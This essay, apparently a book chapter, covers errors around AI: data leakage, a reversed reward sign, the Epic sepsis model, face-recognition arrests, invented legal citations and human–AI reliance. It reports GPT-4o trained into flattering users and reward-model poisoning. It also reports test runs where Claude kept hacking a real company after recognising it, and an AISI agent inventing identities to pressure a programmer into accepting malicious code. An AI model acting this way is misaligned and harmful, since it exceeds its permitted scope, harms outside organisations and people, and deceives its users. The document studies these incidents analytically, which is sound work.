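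Kapoor and Narayanan then examined the prediction of civil wars, where researchers believed that complex models vastly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Every paper that claimed this advantage had leakage, and the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Peer reviewers could not have caught any of these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that scientists fill in a "model info sheet" whose questions would expose each type of leakage before publication.

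### A reversed sign in the code

Researchers at OpenAI described a much stranger failure in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to continue texts in a positive tone. The model earned a reward, r, for continuations that people would rate highly, and paid a penalty, βD, for straying from natural language. D measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from the original model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Training was supposed to maximise

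r − βD.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole expression would give −r + βD, which encourages easily noticed gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty βD, which evidently cancelled the effect on that term, because the model behaved as if training were maximising −r − βD. It wrote fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible.

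This was a slip, because the plan was right but the code did the opposite. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only when training had finished. The people rating the model's texts could see what it was writing but had no way to stop the run.

Bad data can reverse a reward too. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment in which a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, was trained further on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single subject area. Its preferences reversed in seven other areas as well. The harmful data was deliberate, but a developer who accidentally swapped the labels in one batch might also do damage far beyond that batch.

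### Testing a sepsis model against billing codes

Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the organs, and it is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018 Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays.

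Researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC) for Epic's sepsis model, which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's model got 0.63, well below the company's own figure. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

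One of the researchers explained the gap in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise a proxy to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. This is close to leakage, because a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, and the model then gets credit for an unnecessary warning. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives both as possible reasons for the gap, along with the model's limited ability to work in new hospitals.

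Epic seems to have run the test it planned, so the mistake was in the plan. Any hospital could have tested the tool again on its own records, but Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so. One hospital's results are also a poor guide to another's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

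*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, which trains on local records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. As Epic recommends, Wong's team left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. This removed between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

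False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Releasing GPT-4o against the testers' doubts

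Sometimes a second check works and the people in charge overrule it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them into impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the behavior to too much attention to short-term feedback.

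Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Experienced staff also talk to each new model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed the good results against this vague concern and decided to launch. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

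OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". In Reason's terms the launch was a mistake, because the company carried out its decision as intended. The good test results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's user trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the new reward had trained the model to win those same ratings, so a model could pass the trial by flattering users.

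The decision may look worse in hindsight than it was. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and if they often do, overruling them would usually be right. The company has since committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour, even when the metrics are good.

### Bugs that reached Claude's users

A model's answers can also get worse when nobody has retrained it. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's model Claude lowered the quality of its responses, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until a routine change in how traffic was distributed raised the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another, a misconfiguration, occasionally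 put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

The history of the third fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word and added a workaround. The following August, they fixed what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround. It had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, which then began to affect users. The compiler bug was a latent condition, and removing the workaround was a mistake based on the false belief that the root cause had been fixed. The other two faults look like slips, though Anthropic doesn't say what the engineers intended.

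Anthropic had several second checks, including benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated error. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users noticed the problems first, but the three faults overlapped and affected different people at different times, so their complaints seemed contradictory.

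Users complained again in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three changes. The classification in the table is inferred from the company's account.

| Change | In effect | Kind of error | What the checks found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowering the default amount of reasoning | 4 March to 7 April | Mistake: users preferred better answers to faster ones | Tests showed slightly worse answers, and Anthropic accepted the trade-off |
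| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Slip: the code deleted it at every turn instead of once | Human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and staff use all missed the bug |
| Adding an instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Mistake: the instruction also hurt the quality of the code | Weeks of tests found nothing, but a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop |

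The deletion bug is the most instructive of these because so many checks missed it. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff might have found it. Anthropic later had two of its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

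### Wrong settings in hacking tests

Developers and governments test whether models can break into computer systems by having them attack imitation networks. People configure those networks, and configuration errors can harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude reached the real internet, and it broke into the systems of three organisations.

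Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, knew this. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the imaginary target, and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued these attacks even after recognising that the system was real. In another run, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Continuing the attacks was an AI error, but a closed connection would still have prevented the harm.

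Whoever left the connection open may have made a slip or a lapse. Both companies made a mistake in believing it was closed, and neither ran the check that would have corrected them. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the runs, would have helped. The earliest incidents happened in April, but nobody noticed until late July, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and Anthropic reviewed its records. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

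The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a related problem the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the programmer refused.

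AISI had left the internet connection open on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, so a defensible choice became a latent condition. In some runs, staff had also misconfigured the written task, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not succeed by permitted means. This was probably a slip, but it can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with the right instructions behaved the same way. No one had set up live monitoring of the runs. General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour.

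A setup error can also distort a test result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had given the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a first foothold. The test therefore shows that the models can take over a well-defended network from such a foothold, but not whether they could have gained one from outside.

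AISI built the network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. This gave the network a second check of a kind, but a design review can easily miss an error in implementation, and this one was probably a slip or a lapse. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test the two starting points separately.

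### Why disclosed errors give no error rate

The figures of 6 runs in 141,006 at Anthropic (about 1 in 23,500) and 10 in 122 at AISI (about 1 in 12) do not measure how often people make errors. One wrong setting can affect thousands of runs, and both organisations counted only the runs in which a model went on to do something serious. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access, so comparing the two figures is almost no help in judging which organisation was more careful.

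Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain the problems with ChatGPT and Claude because users had noticed them. Leakage in a private test would make a model look better than it is, so no user would complain, and a company that found the leakage would have little incentive to report it. A company that reports many errors may be more careless than its rivals or only more open. Northcutt and colleagues could estimate the rate of label errors because they searched entire test sets rather than relying on complaints. To get a comparable figure for AI companies, someone would have to inspect a random sample of their releases, including those that seemed to go well.

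## Misreading what an AI output means

People can misunderstand the output of a system that works exactly as its designers intended, and be misled by it. An interpretation error is an error about AI in which someone draws a false inference from an output that may itself be correct. People commonly mistake a score for a probability of guilt or illness, fluent wording for confidence, generated text for a retrieved record, or an explanation for the system's actual reasoning. The absence of a warning can also mislead, as when military staff expected a targeting system to flag stale data. How much weight people give to advice is a separate matter from what they think it means.

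### Face matches and the odds of guilt

Police use face recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs. The software scores how alike the two faces in each comparison are, and reports a match when the score is high enough. The score does not measure how likely the person is to have committed the crime, which also depends on how many people's photographs the software searched and on the other evidence.

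Suppose that police search a database of one million people, and that the software wrongly reports a match in one of every 100,000 comparisons between different people. The expected number of false matches is

1,000,000 × (1 / 100,000) = 10.

If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, police have about eleven matches, only one of which is right. Without other evidence, each of those eleven people has about a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit. An officer who knows only that the software makes one false match in 100,000 comparisons may think a match is almost certainly right. That officer has confused the chance that an innocent person matches, which is tiny, with the chance that a person who matches is innocent, which is about 10 in 11.

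The culprit may also be missing from the database. If there is only a 50% chance that he is in it, a given match is right about one time in 22. Police can improve their chances by looking only at the highest score, since the culprit's own photograph will usually score best. But every search has a highest score, even when the culprit isn't in the database.

Independent evidence can change the odds greatly. A match alone leaves odds of 1 to 10 that the person is the culprit. If police then find a partial fingerprint that is 200 times as likely to fit the culprit as an innocent person, the odds become 200 to 10, a probability of about 95 per cent.

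A photo line-up looks like independent evidence, but after a face search it adds little. The witness picks the person who most resembles the culprit, and the software has already selected that person for resembling the culprit. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit 80 per cent of the time and a close lookalike 60 per cent of the time. The witness's choice then multiplies the odds by only 80 / 60, or about 1.3, and the probability of guilt rises from 9 per cent to about 12. (The percentages are invented, but the gain is small whenever the lookalike is a good one.)

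### What police did with the matches

In several US cases, police went straight from a face match to a photo line-up. The match was a lookalike, who stood out because the other photographs showed people who looked less like the suspect. According to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, line-ups tainted in this way led to the wrongful arrest of at least seven people.

By the latest count, Robert Dillon of Florida is the fifteenth person known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face match, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The software had returned a "93 percent match" between Dillon and surveillance footage, and police arrested him nine months after the incident, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Prosecutors filed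 no charges. A match score measures resemblance, but this one is easy to misread as a 93 per cent chance of guilt.

Dillon is white, but most of the people wrongly arrested were Black. Biometric Update notes that most algorithms showed racial bias in US government tests, though the best now show very small differences. Even a moderate difference matters in a large search. If the false-match rate for one group were five times as high, a search of a million members of that group would produce about fifty false matches instead of ten.

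Fifteen is a minimum, because nobody records these arrests systematically. An earlier Washington Post investigation, whose text appears in the AI Incident Database, found eight, which the newspaper said were probably a small sample. It concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the eight people before arresting them, by checking alibis, comparing tattoos or, in one case, following up DNA and fingerprints from the scene.

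A human reviewer does not necessarily prevent the error. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* describes a New York case in which a reviewer chose one man from the search results and the victim then picked him out of six photographs. That identification gave police legal grounds to arrest him, and they appear to have followed their department's policy. The culprit was an Amazon delivery driver, yet police did not ask Amazon about its employee. A police spokesman disputed that the department had made false arrests based on face matches. Police in Detroit and Indiana, by contrast, must have further evidence before they put a matched person in a line-up.

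The harm can be severe. In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children. She spent about six months in jail after a false facial recognition match and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

It is not always clear whether an officer misread a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest, and allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue suing a detective. Prosecutors had dropped the fraud charges against Osorio after he showed he was not at the bank. His complaint says the department's policy treated a match only as a lead. The detective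 made an interpretation error if he thought the match proved identity, but committed a violation if he knew it did not and made the arrest anyway.

Doctors can misread a risk score in the same way. In the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, Emory's threshold was a score of 37, but at most 26 per cent of the patients flagged at any site had sepsis. A doctor at Emory who took a score of 37 to mean a 37 per cent chance of sepsis would have overestimated the risk.

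### Fluent wording and confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it might write next, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence in an answer. Users normally see only the words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge from the words alone whether an answer is right.

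The researchers recruited 301 adults in the United States and gave each 40 questions with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 participants read each answer with the model's default explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence.

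One comparison used the area under the curve to measure how well confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers' confidence scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the default explanations conveyed little of it.

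The other comparison was of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is true. The researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |average confidence − share correct|,

where n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. If a reader gives 95 per cent to sixty answers, of which 60 per cent are right, and 50 per cent to forty answers, of which half are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.21. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' error was about 0.29. It was almost the same for people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic (0.289) as for those who did not (0.292). On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from overconfidence in the model.

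Some of that overconfidence may come from the experiment's design. The researchers chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 per cent of them. People used to more accurate chatbots would naturally have guessed too high. The design cannot easily explain the poor discrimination, because discrimination measures whether people trust right answers more than wrong ones, not how much they trust answers overall. The models are also several generations old, and the experiment did not cover long, open-ended answers.

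### How often current models guess

Readers would have less need to detect guesses if models admitted when they did not know. Some current models usually do and others usually don't. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark of factual questions. *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave November 2026 rates of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rates listed in the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 4 per cent, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

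These figures are easy to misread. The calculation leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of its answers are false. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79 per cent, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12 per cent of its answers were wrong. The table compares it with two older OpenAI models, for which Kalai and colleagues give results on SimpleQA, a different set of factual questions.

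| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong answers as a share of all misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |

Fable 5.2 guessed on more than half of the questions it missed, but of its answers that were outright right or wrong, only about 13 per cent were wrong. The two older models got nearly the same number of questions right, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many false answers, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge a model. A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, since a model could get one by refusing to answer nearly everything. Because the rates differ so much between models, someone who has learned to trust a model that usually declines questions it can't answer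 may be badly misled after switching to one that doesn't.

### Invented court citations

A lawyer who takes a language model's citation for a search result has mistaken generated text for a retrieved record. A traditional legal database returns either a record that somebody put there or no result, while a language model builds its answer piece by piece from what is likely to come next. Because legal citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, volume numbers and page numbers, a model trained on many thousands of them can produce one that looks perfect but refers to no actual case.

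A model connected to a real legal database can still hallucinate. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools that retrieve documents before writing. The model still composes the answer, so it can misquote a real case or misstate what the court decided. These errors are harder to catch than an invented case because the citation leads to a real document.

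Where an AI output appears can make it easier to misread. In 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited a case that did not exist. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. Search engines used to return only pages that people had written, and an AI answer on the same screen is easy to mistake for one of those pages.

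Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely cited count. It had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 eleven months earlier. The quarterly numbers have begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the quarter. Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more of the recent decisions, but he attributes it largely to better models and tools. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

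Charlotin explains that the count covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which this was only alleged. It cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain such material, because nobody knows how many fakes went unnoticed. National counts use other rules. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of those cases, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot for the most tear-jerking victim statement possible and used the result, so no misreading was involved.

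Most people in the US part of Charlotin's database are not lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company, analysed the 1,492 American entries listed in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases, about one in five. Where the database recorded a payment of more than a dollar, the median was $3,000. Vaquill AI also describes some of the best-known decisions:

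| Case | What the court imposed | What counted against the lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mata v. Avianca (2023) | $5,000 | Conscious avoidance of the truth and misleading statements to the court |
| People v. Crabill (2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served | Not alerting the court, and falsely blaming an intern |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (2025–26) | $110,204 | Deleting the fake cases but keeping the legal claims they supported |
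| Fletcher v. Experian (2026) | $2,500 | Not being forthcoming or accepting responsibility |
| Lnu v. Blanche (2026) | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from practice before the court | Not disclosing the use of AI when correcting the errors |

In all five cases, the courts gave heavy weight to how the lawyers behaved around or after the discovery of the error. In a Delaware case, three lawyers broke conduct rules, but the judge fined only two of them $3,000. The third, who had received the brief at the last minute, took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Courts can also remove a lawyer from a case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him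 to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs.

Judges have relied on invented cases too. Charlotin lists a 2026 decision in which Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order for this reason. ChatGPT also invented police testimony in a New Mexico murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

Not all of these are interpretation errors. In 2023 a lawyer could plausibly have believed that ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. After three years of publicity, many lawyers who file invented cases probably know that chatbots make things up and didn't check, so they hold no false belief about the output. Skipping a required check is a violation if they did it knowingly and a lapse if they forgot. People who represent themselves are more likely to have misunderstood the output.

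### Explanations written after the answer

A reader may also assume that an explanation describes how the system reached its answer. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, that assumption would have been wrong. The researchers took whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They asked the model to explain that answer only afterwards, so the explanation played no part in the choice.

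One physics question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. It gave the same answer when the researchers told it how confident to sound, but its reasons changed to suit the instruction. When they told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When they told it to be sure and brief, it wrote that velocity is "conserved in collisions", which is also wrong (momentum is conserved).

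The second experiment measured how such explanations affected people's judgment. Another 179 participants saw explanations with three levels of stated certainty and three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. People trusted answers with short explanations more than answers with none, and trusted those with long explanations most. Yet they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the curve of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none.

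The researchers didn't ask whether participants believed that the explanations described the model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how common that false belief is. It does show that explanations can raise trust without improving judgment, which makes the belief dangerous. Specialists might have noticed the bad physics.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes of overly convincing explanations, neither of which they tested. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long and detailed ones, so training may reward persuasive text. A model that has already given an answer may also go on to write whatever fits it. Newer models often write out their reasoning before answering, which can influence the answer, but the length of that reasoning is still a poor guide to how hard the question is or how reliable the answer is. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination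 to Homogenization* gives the example of a model that may produce a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before adding 2 and 3.

### When a predictable misreading is a design error

Some of these errors come from how the output is presented. A "93 percent match" looks like a probability, and an invented citation looks like a real one. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants' confidence fell when an explanation began "I am not sure" and rose when it began "I am sure". To simulate a system whose wording reflects its uncertainty, the researchers then kept only the judgments for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models. Nobody had trained the participants, so much of the original error must have come from the wording.

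But a reader misled by the wording still has a false belief, and that is an error about AI whoever caused it. The presentation may also be an error in AI. By the competent-team standard, a predictable misreading becomes a design error under two conditions. The first is that the team knew about the misreading, or would have learned of it by watching ordinary people use the product. The second is that the team could have prevented it at reasonable cost, without making the output much less useful. The identical levers in the B-17 met both conditions once Chapanis had investigated the crashes.

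Developers of legal research tools have known about invented citations since at least 2023. A company that owns a database of cases can automatically check that each cited case exists before showing it to a lawyer, so leaving out that check now looks like a design error. Detecting a subtle misstatement of a real judgment is much harder, and a competent team might miss one. The maker of a general chatbot may have no case database, but it can still link each claim to a source or mark the claims that have none.

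A supplier of face recognition software could show beside each result the expected number of false matches, which it can estimate from the size of the database and its own test figures. A written warning that a match is only a lead is a weaker remedy. The Kentucky department allegedly had a policy saying this, and its detective still arrested the wrong man. If tests show that users keep misreading the output despite a warning, a competent team would change the output.

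Wording that matches a model's internal confidence can still mislead people when that confidence is misplaced, and both multiple-choice models in the experiments were overconfident. The matched wording also did not help participants answer more questions correctly, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. By contrast, a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation, and a detective with a doubtful match can check an alibi.

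## Relying on AI too much or too little

A person who understands an AI's output correctly still has to decide whether to act on it. Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. People can rely on it too much, by following it when it is wrong, or too little, by overruling it when it is right.

| | The person follows | The person overrules |
| --- | --- | --- |
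| The AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: the person discards a correct answer |
| The AI is wrong | Over-reliance: the person accepts an error | Appropriate reliance |

The person deciding does not know which row applies. Overruling a wrong answer may not be enough either, since a doctor who rejects one mistaken diagnosis can replace it with another.

### The accuracy of a person and an AI together

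Let a be the AI's accuracy, s the chance that the person ends up right when the AI is right, and d the chance that the person ends up right when the AI is wrong. The accuracy of the two together is

a·s + (1 − a)·d.

Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases (a = 0.9), and the person keeps 95% of its right answers (s = 0.95) and corrects 30% of its wrong ones (d = 0.3). The team scores 0.855 + 0.03 = 0.885. A person who would score 0.8 alone does better with the AI's help, but would score 0.9 by accepting every answer without reading it. In a thousand cases, the person corrects 30 of the AI's 100 errors but changes 45 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones.

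Adding a person improves on the AI only when the errors caught outnumber the right answers spoiled:

(1 − a)·d > a·(1 − s).

In this example, d would have to be above 0.45. A better AI makes the condition harder to meet. If a rises to 0.99 and s stays at 0.95, the person changes about 50 right answers in a thousand to wrong ones and has only 10 errors to catch. However, the formula counts all errors as equally bad, and a reviewer who catches thirty fatal errors is well worth having even if they introduce forty-five trivial ones.

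### What experiments on human–AI teams have found

The example is typical of published experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

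The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
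| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. That would explain both rows, but their analysis didn't test it.

The experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked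 only 30 papers at each stage.

Neither analysis shows that people should leave the work to machines. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, though experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways. The 2024 losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average gain (g = 0.19) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

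Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 essay in the journal JAMA in which doctors argue that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also outperforms doctors using AI.

### Automation bias

Automation bias occurs when people rely on a system's advice or silence instead of making their own checks. Psychologists first studied its two forms in aviation. In an omission error, a pilot misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In a commission error, a pilot follows a wrong instruction from the aid even though other instruments contradict it.

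*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the early experiments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computerised aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Students who had only their instruments outperformed those who also had the aid.

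In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as prone to omission and commission errors as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because a trained person can question an instruction on the screen but has nothing to question when no instruction appears.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

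In the best-known medical experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

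The last column of the table applies the accuracy formula to the published rates, using a = 0.7 because 28 of the 40 test suggestions were right.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Overall, if 70% of suggestions are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

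The effect was very large in all three groups (r between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is the maximum), but experience reduced it. When the suggested grade was too high, inexperienced readers followed it much more than the others did, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

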